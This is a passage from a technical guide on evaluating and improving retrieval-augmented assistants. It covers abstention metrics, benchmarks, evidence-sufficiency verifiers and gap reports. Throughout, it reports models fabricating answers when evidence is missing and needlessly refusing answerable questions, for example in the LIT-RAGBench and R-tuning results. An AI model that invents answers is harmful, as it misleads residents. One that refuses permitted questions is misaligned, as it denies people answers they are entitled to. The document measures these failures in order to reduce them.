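| Harmonic mean of precision and accuracy | 2R / (R + W + F + T) | **62.1%** | 57.9% |

"Coverage" here is the share of parts that the assistant answers, whether or not the evidence supports an answer. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The over-refusal rate is the same as Mohammadi's unnecessary-withholding rate, and abstention recall is 100% minus the unsupported-claim rate.

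Assistant A has higher accuracy, and Assistant B has higher precision. A gives 24 more right answers than B but also 34 more wrong ones, so B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. Accuracy can't exceed 60% on this test because 80 parts have no answer in the papers. Some evaluations therefore calculate accuracy over only the answerable questions, which gives 90% for A and 70% for B.

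The harmonic mean of precision and accuracy favours guessing. Each additional answer adds 1 to the denominator, and a correct one also adds 2 to the numerator. On average, answering therefore raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For Assistant A, that threshold is 31%, which corresponds to a penalty of only 0.45 points for a wrong answer. The threshold can never exceed 50%, and it is lower for weaker systems.

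Several of these figures depend on how many unanswerable parts the tester includes. If there were only 20 instead of 80, and both assistants behaved as before, A would abstain on 12 and fabricate 8 answers, while B would abstain on 19 and fabricate one. Abstention F1 would then be 66.7% for A and 52.1% for B, which reverses the ranking in the table. Abstention recall and the over-refusal rate would stay the same, because each is calculated from only one kind of part, answerable or unanswerable.

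If the assistants attach a confidence score to each answer, the tester can also compare their error rates at equal coverage. The tester sorts each assistant's answers by confidence, keeps the most confident ones up to a chosen share of all parts, and counts how many of those are wrong. Assistant B answered 90 parts, or 45%, and 6.7% of its answers were wrong. If only 4 of A's 90 most confident answers were wrong, A's error rate at 45% coverage would be 4.4%. The council could then get fewer wrong answers from A than from B by having its software withhold A's other 58 answers.

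### A hallucination rate whose denominator moves

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It measures what models remember, so they get no documents or search tools. The prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and two of the published figures are:

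- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score applies a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers.

Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test, in early December 2026, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't get right (rounding in the published figures allows 51% to 63%). This share is the hallucination rate, and it is much higher than the share of the model's answers that were wrong, which was about 13%.

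The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model might answer 40% of the questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and decline 48%, which gives it a hallucination rate of 12/60, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to most of the questions it declined, it might answer 79% correctly and 12% wrongly, and decline 9%. Its hallucination rate rises to 12/21, or 57%, although it makes no more errors than before.

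A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model either. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%, and the next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that answered 5% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 8% of the rest would also have an 8% rate, but it would give more wrong answers than right ones.

The hallucination rate is useful because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a right one. But each model's rate covers a different set of questions, because the denominator depends on which questions the model got right. In a RAG test, the tester can decide in advance which parts of a question the papers don't cover, and use the same denominator for every system.

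The net score has a different weakness, which is that a program that abstained on every question would score 0. That would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Still, the net score can distinguish models with similar accuracy. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% accuracy and a net score of 33. Gemini 3 Pro therefore answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 22%.

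### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues, mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so it can measure both the recall and the precision of abstention. A small judge model decides whether each response abstains, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was generally high among the 20 models they tested. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of clinical dialogues. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

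To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in maths and science, where this training is supposed to help. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, also became more accurate on answerable questions, so an accuracy score would have shown only the improvement. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The same test on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

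Later experiments found the same weakness in newer open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes school maths problems with one necessary fact removed. Despite a warning in the prompt that information might be missing, reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters abstained less reliably than people did, and the gap between answering and abstaining was wider than in their ordinary versions. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going.

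A prompt can nevertheless make a large difference. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 744 questions, some of them from AbstentionBench. With no instruction about abstaining, the models abstained on 47% and 48% of the unanswerable questions. A two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information allowed it, and otherwise to abstain, raised these rates to 75% and 79%. Needless abstention stayed below 1%, and accuracy on answerable questions remained at about 90%. Much of the measured weakness therefore came from the models' default behaviour, as in Mohammadi's pilot, but even with the instruction they answered at least a fifth of the unanswerable questions.

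Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested larger commercial models on six of the datasets. On maths problems with missing information, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 never abstained needlessly (100% abstention precision), but they answered about a third of the questions that had no answer (62–68% recall).

On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 3 had the best accuracy of the three (82%) and the worst abstention recall (20%). AbstentionBench counts a FreshQA question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the latest training cut-off of the models it was designed to test. A newer model may know the new answer, so the low recall may not be a fault. The samples also seem small, with as few as 14 unanswerable questions in one dataset.

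AbstentionBench has no class for a partly answerable question like the one about the bridge. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark's problems are either answerable or unanswerable.

### Needless refusals with documents

*LIT-RAGBench* measures over-refusal in RAG directly. It asks 54 answerable questions in Japanese and the same 54 in English, each with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. The prompt instructs the model to answer from the passages and to say so if they don't contain the evidence. These are the results for four of the 15 models, all from 2024 or 2025:

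| Model | Correct abstention, Japanese | Correct abstention, English | Over-refusal, Japanese | Over-refusal, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% | 86.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at abstaining, but it also refused 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English. GPT-5 abstained correctly almost as often and refused five. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so more needless refusals don't always come with better abstention. With so few questions, each refusal moves the rate by nearly two percentage points, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini in English comes from four questions.

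In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on a larger set of questions about the video game Minecraft. The search component could use only pages from the game's wiki as they stood in March 2025. Those pages contain the answers to 700 of the questions, while the other 300 concern pages that players created later. They report how often each model correctly abstains on the 300, how often it attempts the 700, and how accurately it answers the 700.

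Supplying five retrieved passages raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and average accuracy from 24.3% to 68.5%. Larger models were more accurate but not significantly better at abstaining. Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain, did so correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the correct abstention rate does not measure these needless refusals.

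These rates depend on what counts as an abstention. When asked about copper horse armour, which players added to the wiki after March 2025, one model replied that it was not a recognised item and would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues don't count such denials as correct abstentions, because old pages can't show that an item doesn't exist today. Under this rule, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention for 8 of 13 models when they had no passages, but this finding changes if denials count as abstentions. With passages, the effect varied between models.

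The tester also has to define a needless refusal. The search component failed to return the passage with the answer for 9% of the 700 answerable questions. A model that abstains on one of these may be right about the passages it has, but the player still doesn't get an answer that the wiki contains. A test of the model should therefore count a question as answerable only if the retrieved passages support an answer, while a test of the whole service should count every question that the collection can answer.

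### Refusing what the model remembers

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues found another kind of over-refusal. They identified questions that a model could usually answer from memory, then checked whether it refused them when given retrieved passages. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, refused none of these questions without passages, but refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages.

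Zhou and colleagues then trained the model to refuse. One method, R-tuning, finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". When all ten passages were irrelevant, R-tuning raised the F1 score for refusals from 34% to 58%, and the share of responses that were either correct answers or appropriate refusals rose from 29% to 46%. But the model now refused 67.8% of the questions it could answer from memory, a problem that reporting only the first two results would hide.

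R-tuning didn't reliably improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) either. The study measures calibration with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. After R-tuning, the score worsened from 0.325 to 0.408 with ten irrelevant passages but improved from 0.245 to 0.191 with no passages.

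Under the strict rule that suits the council's assistant, however, a refusal can count as over-refusal only when a relevant passage is present, so refusing after ten irrelevant passages doesn't count. The table includes a second method, in-context fine-tuning with irrelevant passages, which trains the model to answer from memory if it can and otherwise refuse.

| Training | Refused known questions, ten irrelevant passages | Refused all questions, ten irrelevant passages | Refused all questions, one relevant and nine irrelevant passages |
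|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 36.3% | 0.0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 71.7% | 7.0% |
| In-context fine-tuning | 27.0% | 42.3% | 23.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context fine-tuning reduces over-refusal and R-tuning makes it worse. That is correct for a service that is allowed to answer from memory. But when the same responses are scored under the strict rule, which does not accept answers from memory, R-tuning is the better of the two methods. It abstains more often when the evidence is missing and refuses less often when the evidence is there.

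### What an evaluation should print

At a minimum, an evaluation of a RAG system should give:

- **The five counts**, plus the number of safety refusals. Readers can use them to calculate every rate in the first table except those that need confidence scores.
- **The fabrication rate on uncovered parts, and the over-refusal and wrong-answer rates on covered parts.** For Assistant A these are 40.0%, 3.3% and 6.7%, and for Assistant B 5.0%, 28.3% and 1.7%. As *Knowing When Not to Answer* explains, good results on answerable questions and poor ones on unanswerable questions point to a model that answers too readily, while the opposite pattern points to excessive caution.
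- **Coverage and precision among answers**, because a resident sees only the answers that the assistant gives. If the system provides confidence scores, the evaluation should also give error rates at several levels of coverage.
- **The score at a penalty chosen in advance, next to the score of a program that always abstains.** Such a program would get 0 under a penalty rule but an abstention F1 of 57% on the invented test above, so an F1 of 60% would be a poor result.
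- **The rules behind the counts.** These include whether "answerable" refers to the retrieved passages or the whole collection, whether answers from memory are allowed, and whether a denial or a partial answer counts as an abstention.
- **The uncertainty.** With 34 needless refusals among 120 covered parts, chance alone could move Assistant B's over-refusal rate by about eight points either way. The judge model's error rate on hand-labelled responses belongs beside that margin.

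## Checking whether the retrieved passages are enough

An assistant that fabricates too often needs a way to detect missing evidence. The search component does not provide one, because it returns its best few passages for every question, including questions that no document answers. If the question is about the bridge's annual upkeep cost, a council paper may get the highest retrieval score even though it sets out only how the bridge will be maintained, not what that will cost.

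The model that writes the answer also often fails to detect that evidence is missing. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 300 questions with enough evidence and 300 without. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions without enough evidence. Phi-4 answered the fewest of these, but it also refused 18.3% of the questions with enough evidence.

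### Thresholds on search scores

The check that takes the least computation uses the retrieval score, which the system already has. The system declines to answer if even the best passage scores below some cut-off. This can catch questions that are far from the collection's subject, but it is much weaker on questions that are on the subject and that the passages don't answer. Chen and colleagues showed this with a similar signal, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this signal scored 0.993 at telling answerable questions from unrelated ones in SQuAD 2.0, but only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage. A council could use such a cut-off to turn away questions about another country's tax law, but it would let the upkeep question through.

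### Trained verifiers

A verifier is a model, usually a small one, trained to judge evidence. Chen and colleagues built one called RINSE, which reads the question and passages before the assistant writes anything. It adds up three signals:

- whether some passage covers each short stretch of the question
- whether any passage contains text that a question-answering model prefers to "no answer"
- whether the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, after it reads the passages together, resembles its state when the evidence is sufficient.

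They tested it on six datasets by pairing sufficient evidence with a similar but insufficient version and counting how often each method scored the sufficient one higher. Ties counted as half.

| Method | What it uses | Average score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPR | Relevance of the passages | 0.721 | 25 ms |
| Self-RAG | Relevance of the passages, judged by a 7B model | 0.746 | 44 ms |
| P(True) | A 1.5B model's confidence in its own answer | 0.635 | 164 ms |
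| RINSE | The three signals above | 0.837 | 37 ms |
| Sufficiency prompt, 1.5B model | A written judgement | 0.540 | 5,566 ms |
| Sufficiency prompt, GPT-6 Luna | A written judgement | 0.784 | Not given |

No single signal was best on every dataset. The second signal was close to chance (0.508) on NeoQA's invented news stories because the articles still contained plausible answers after the needed fact was removed. It could fail in the same way on a maintenance plan that gives a single total budget for all the council's bridges.

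SURE-RAG, the verifier by Qiu and colleagues, checks the assistant's drafted answer and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient. The assistant may send only a supported draft. If the draft is refuted because it gives the building cost as £41.2 million and the construction account has £14.2 million, the assistant should correct the figure. If the draft is labelled insufficient because no paper has an upkeep cost, the assistant should search again or report the gap.

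SURE-RAG first scores each passage separately for whether it supports the draft, refutes it or does neither. Simple ways of combining these scores fail. Taking the highest support score lets through "The lead designer trained in Leeds" on the strength of Anna Reid's profile, even if no paper names Reid as the lead designer. Taking the average can bury one clear contradiction among four neutral passages. SURE-RAG instead computes several features of the whole set, including coverage of the draft's claims, the strongest support and refutation, disagreement between passages, and uncertainty about the retrieval. A simple classifier turns these into a probability for each label. The final score is

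s = P(supported) − βu,

where u measures uncertainty and β sets how much it counts. The assistant answers if "supported" is the most likely label and s reaches a threshold.

On a test made from HotpotQA, SURE-RAG reached an F1 of 0.895, averaged over the three labels. Averaging the passage scores gave 0.652, and taking the highest gave 0.595. GPT-4o, used as a judge on a matched sample, got 0.728. But a model given the question, draft and passages together reached 0.889, so the main advantage of SURE-RAG's features is that they let a developer see why it blocked an answer.

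When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of cases it scored highest, 16.4% of its answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. When the methods answered 70% of cases, SURE-RAG had no advantage, and over half of the answers from either method lacked support. These figures suggest that only about a third of the drafts were supported, in which case even a perfect verifier would have done no better at 70%.

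The result did not carry over to HaluBench, a set of more natural answers with hallucinations, where SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting bad answers was 0.334 and GPT-4o's was 0.739. A verifier trained on short factual answers may not work on the paragraphs a council's own assistant writes.

### Signals inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, can contain information about missing evidence even when the answer doesn't reflect that information. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for it in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the activations just before each model began to answer, and subtracted the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. The difference is a direction in activation space.

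Each combination of layer and prompt position gives a different direction. To choose one, Lavi and colleagues added each direction to the activations and measured how much more likely the model became to start its reply with "unanswerable". The best directions came from the middle layers. The unanswerability score for a new question is the dot product of its activations with the chosen direction, and the question is classified as unanswerable if the score is above a threshold.

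On new questions from the same dataset, the direction detected 83.6% of unanswerable questions with Llama and 81.9% with Gemma. An ordinary classifier trained on the activations detected slightly more, at 87.0% and 86.4%. But on datasets that neither method had seen, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction. Some of the remaining errors came from the test labels, which were wrong for 26 of the 100 misclassified questions that the researchers inspected.

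The score takes almost no extra computation if the assistant's own model is open, because the model has to read the passages anyway. If the model is closed, a developer can run a small open one alongside it, as RINSE does. Adding the direction to make the model more cautious is a worse idea, because at the highest strength tested, the models abstained on 95.2% of answerable questions, almost as often as on unanswerable ones (96.8%).

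### A judge model that reads the passages

The most compute-intensive check is to ask a large language model whether the passages are enough. Joren and colleagues use the definition given earlier, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so their check can run in a live service. They prompt the model to list the questions it must settle to reach a verdict, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic, then to answer them and output 1 if the passages are enough or 0 if they are not.

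To test automatic judges, people labelled whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer the question in 115 difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with their labels in 93.0% of cases when the prompt included a worked example and 87.0% when it didn't. With the example, it made eight mistakes, judging passages sufficient when they weren't in four cases and insufficient when they were enough in the other four. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper judge, agreed in 87.8% of cases. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the passages agreed in 80.9%, but a live service can't do this because it doesn't know the correct answer in advance.

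The table shows how some models from 2024 answered the same hand-labelled cases. Only about 52 of the cases had insufficient passages, so one case changes a model's percentages for that group by nearly two percentage points.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
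| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the passages were insufficient, the models here answered correctly far less often than the 35–62% that Joren and colleagues found on larger datasets. Those datasets include more questions that a model can answer by guessing or from memory, and some of the apparent successes are labelling errors by the judge.

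Giving a model insufficient passages can be worse than giving it none. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary by two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval fell short, and these may be harder.

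Abstaining whenever the judge labels the passages insufficient would lose the answers that models get right despite that label. Joren and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to predict whether an answer was wrong from both the judge's label and the model's confidence. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only a small share of them, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70%. It made no difference for Gemma on the harder MuSiQue questions.

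They used FLAMe to label whether the passages were sufficient. Because FLAMe can't read long texts, they split the passages into chunks and called the passages sufficient if any single chunk was. This rule misses answers that need facts from two chunks. The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper also swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone who reuses it needs to correct it first.

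Whether to include confidence depends on whether the service allows answers from memory. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, a 2026 paper on calibration, defines sufficiency as a particular model's chance of answering correctly, so the same passages can be sufficient for one model and not for another. Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, which fits the strict rule suggested earlier for the council's assistant. On NeoQA, where the models could not answer from memory, four methods that relied on a generated answer scored only 0.503 to 0.520.

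Chen and colleagues also ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model. Its average score was 0.784, which means it approved sufficient passages 57 percentage points more often than insufficient ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap on the 115 hand-labelled cases was about 86 points. The two tests use different questions, but the GPT-6 Luna result is a reason not to expect 93% accuracy on carefully built near misses.

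### Labels for partial evidence

A yes-or-no judge labels papers insufficient when they cover only part of the bridge question, so it has to check each part separately, which takes three times as much computation.

Some researchers use finer labels instead. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) has four levels: unsupported, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extra material. At the partial level, a necessary fact is missing, so the model should abstain. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark by Zhang and Wu (2026) has five levels, and according to Mohammadi, one of them is partial support from which the reader can still infer an answer. "Partial" therefore means different things on the two scales. Both scales apply to questions with a single answer, so the bridge question still needs to be checked part by part.

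Zhang and Wu also found that models answer too readily when sources conflict. Fact-checking systems have similar trouble. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known error rate. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) use it to choose which passages to show a human reviewer. Their method returns one set of passages that may support a claim and another that may contradict it. If one council paper puts the building cost at £14.2 million and another at £15.9 million, the reviewer should see both.

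To set the threshold for support at a 90% target:

1. Collect claims for which people have marked the supporting passages, say 99 of them.
2. Have a scoring model estimate how strongly each marked passage supports its claim, and keep the highest score for each claim.
3. Sort the 99 scores from high to low and take the 90th as the threshold. In general, with n claims and an allowed miss rate α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
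4. For a new claim, return every retrieved passage that scores at least this much.

The set will then contain at least one truly supporting passage with probability at least 1 − α. A second threshold gives the same guarantee for contradicting passages, and both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2α. They require that the new claim come from the same kind of source as the labelled ones and that the search have retrieved a supporting (or contradicting) passage.

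The second condition excludes the upkeep question. If no retrieved paper gives the cost, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the system will approve an invented figure.

Jenkins and Cardei set a 90% target and measured rates of 92.1% for support and 92.9% for contradiction on VitaminC, a set of claims about Wikipedia edits. The support sets averaged 3.3 passages, fewer than half of which supported the claim. On FEVER, another set of claims, the rates fell to 83.3% and 81.5%, apparently because the calibration and test claims came from different Wikipedia pages.

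The guarantee also doesn't cover the verdict on whether a claim is supported. With a weaker scoring model, the support sets on VitaminC still succeeded 87.7% of the time, but they doubled in size, and the verdict was right on only 51.6% of the claims scored. Always answering "supported" would have been right on 99.9% of those claims.

In a small trial with live retrieval, the search found nothing that supported or contradicted 142 of 194 claims, yet the system didn't abstain on any of them. Most of the 194 claims, however, were statements that the context lacked something, which a verifier built for ordinary facts may handle badly. A developer should keep such statements out of the verifier or check them separately.

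### Choosing the threshold

All these checks except a plain yes-or-no judge produce a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Each cut-off gives a recall on missing evidence (the share the check flags among questions without enough evidence) and a false-alarm rate (the share it flags among questions with enough evidence).

Take 1,000 single-part questions to the council's assistant, 400 of them without enough evidence. Without a check, suppose the assistant fabricates answers to half of those 400 and correctly answers 90% of the other 600. That gives 200 fabrications and 540 good answers. If the check's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, then

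fabrications avoided = 200 × recall

good answers lost = 540 × false-alarm rate.

The table compares three invented settings. The gain is L points for each fabrication avoided, minus one point for each good answer lost.

| Setting | Recall | False alarms | Fabrications avoided | Good answers lost | Gain, L = 1 | Gain, L = 3 | Gain, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 5% | 100 | 27 | **73** | 273 | 873 |
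| Middle | 80% | 20% | 160 | 108 | 52 | **372** | 1,332 |
| Strict | 95% | 50% | 190 | 270 | −80 | 300 | **1,440** |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one avoids 60 more fabrications and loses 81 more good answers, so it is worthwhile if L is above 1.35. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one avoids another 30 fabrications and loses another 162 good answers, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 5.4. The calculation leaves out wrong answers to covered questions, some of which the check would also stop.

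The share of questions with missing evidence matters as much as the penalty. If that share were 10% instead of 40%, the lenient setting would avoid 25 fabrications and lose about 40 good answers, so it would be worth using only if L were above 1.6. A check tuned on a test set where half the questions are unanswerable may therefore be far too strict for a service whose search usually finds the evidence.

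Real checks can perform worse than any of these rows. When Chen and colleagues ran RINSE before their 12 models, the average share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. On the council's 1,000 questions, that would avoid 50 fabrications and lose 47 answers, not all of them correct. This is a clear gain at L = 3 and roughly break-even at L = 1. The check also cut the models' writing time by 13.3%.

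They had set the threshold on other datasets, which may explain part of the weak result. Lavi and colleagues found that their direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but that the best threshold differed between datasets. Resetting the threshold for each dataset brought performance to within 2.6% of a direction made for that dataset. The council can do the same with a few hundred of its own labelled questions, and should then measure recall and false alarms on questions it didn't use for tuning.

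A false alarm does less harm if the system searches again instead of refusing, since the resident may still get the answer, but later.

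## Writing an answer that covers the supported parts and reports the rest

Once a system has judged the evidence for each part of a question, it still has to write the reply, and errors can enter here too. The model may drop a condition from a sentence that it read correctly, or present a nearby figure as the one the resident asked for. The following procedure guards against both:

1. Split the question into parts, as for scoring. Keep the details that identify each part, such as which bridge and which year.
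2. Match each part to passages. Record the exact sentence that answers it and the document it comes from. A part with no such sentence is uncovered.
3. Draft from the recorded sentences only, with a source for each statement.
4. Check the draft claim by claim. Compare each statement with its source for subject, amount, period and conditions, and correct, narrow or delete it if they differ.
5. Write a gap report for every part that still has no answer.

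The experiments test single steps of this procedure rather than the whole. The fourth step matters only if the check can change the reply. *MARO* describes a system of the same name that answers questions using 245 Korean policy reports. Its language model plans, drafts, selects, writes and verifies in turn. In one answer, the system named two cement plants in Danyang that no retrieved passage mentions. Both names first appeared in an early draft and remained unchanged in the final text. The verifier compares the final claims with the passages, but in the standard version it only records its verdict, without changing the answer.

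The researchers also traced 195 claims in 20 of the system's answers. Retrieved passages supported 79% of the claims, and 10% contradicted a retrieved source, mostly because the model had misread a table cell or assigned a number to the wrong item. The sampled answers were more complete than those of a simpler system, so these rates may not hold for all of the system's answers.

### What a gap report contains

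A useful gap report has four elements. The example assumes that the search found a maintenance plan for all the council's bridges.

| Element | Bridge example |
|---|---|
| What the system looked for | An annual upkeep cost for the new bridge |
| Where it looked | Committee minutes, construction accounts and maintenance plans |
| What it found instead | £900,000 over five years for all the council's bridges together |
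| What would settle the question | A maintenance budget for this bridge alone |

The list of places searched should come from the software's search log, because a model that writes the list itself can include searches that never happened. The assistant should state the nearest finding with its subject and period, so that the resident doesn't mistake it for the answer. If nothing close turned up, the assistant can leave this element out. The last element describes a kind of document, because naming a particular one, such as "the 2027 maintenance contract", would be a fabrication unless a retrieved paper mentions it.

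A missing figure is different from a figure of zero. If the papers contain nothing about upkeep, writing "The bridge has no upkeep cost" or putting "none" in a table cell is a fabrication. Similarly, if an inspection report contains no mention of cracks, the assistant can't reply that the inspectors found none.

Ordinary software can also cause this error. A program that stores missing values as 0 would give £14.2 million as the combined cost of building the bridge and maintaining it for a year, when that total is unknown. Storing a separate status for each part, such as "found" or "not found", prevents this and still allows the program to report a real zero. If the contract states that the builder maintains the bridge free of charge for the first year, £0 is the right answer for that year.

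### How far instructions go

The simplest way to get this behaviour is to ask for it, and in Mohammadi's pilot a short instruction nearly eliminated invented answers. Setiawan tested more carefully what such instructions can do, by giving three small models the same questions with four kinds of evidence. Each set had five passages:

- **Good:** all five contain the answer.
- **Diluted:** three contain the answer and two do not.
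- **Missing:** all five are on the subject, but none contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** one contains a planted wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

Setiawan compared five policies. The first was a plain prompt to answer using only the context. The second added an instruction to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and the third also included an instruction to reason step by step about whether the context was enough. The last two kept the abstention instruction and added a check against the model's memory. One compared the model's answer from the passages with its answer from memory, and the other used a separate model to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory.

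The table averages results over the three models and two question sets. The last column covers questions that the model had answered correctly when given good evidence and the abstention instruction.

| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence good | Withheld known answers, evidence diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
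| Instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Instruction plus reasoning | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Comparison with memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

The instruction worked almost perfectly when evidence was missing. When the evidence was good, it reduced the share of questions answered by 12 percentage points, although just over half of the lost answers had been wrong. Asking for reasoning had little effect except to increase needless abstention.

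The instruction did much less against misleading evidence, because a false passage still counts as sufficient. The failure was worst on simple factual questions, where models given the instruction still answered 43–74% of the time, compared with 14–28% on questions that combine several facts. Setiawan suggests that a changed name often breaks the link between those facts, which makes the problem easier to notice.

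The two memory checks would be little help to the council. A model is unlikely to have learned what a local bridge cost, and when it has no confident answer of its own, both policies accept whatever the passages support. A second council document that gives the same figure would be a better check. Setiawan leaves agreement between passages to future work.

### Making a claim less specific

When the fourth step finds a doubtful claim, deleting it also loses whatever part of it was sound. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose an alternative called Selective Abstraction:

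1. The model writes a full response, splits it into single claims and gives each a confidence score.
2. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of versions, each less specific than the last. The series ends with no claim at all.
3. The model scores the versions, and the method keeps the most specific one above the threshold.
4. The model joins the chosen versions into a new text.

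Suppose the claim is that the aviator Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, and the model is 60% confident of the day, 80% of the month and 95% of the year. With a confidence threshold of 85%, the new text gives only the year of her birth, 1897.

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many entities fit a claim. If N people are listed in the database Wikidata and n of them fit the claim, its information is

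I = 1 − log n / log N.

"Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.4 million people and scores 0.39, while "Born in England" fits 135,340 and scores 0.28. A claim that fits everybody scores 0, which is a reason to avoid empty statements such as "The bridge will need some maintenance".

The tests of Selective Abstraction used five models, 183 requests for biographies and 76 requests on other subjects. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but keeps less information, so the methods were compared by their average error rate over the range of information kept. With Selective Abstraction, this average was 20.7% lower on the biographies and 13.2% lower on the other requests than when doubtful claims were deleted. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. The improvement was only 7–8% over a simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim without a ranked series.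 People and judge models generally chose the less specific responses over the originals.

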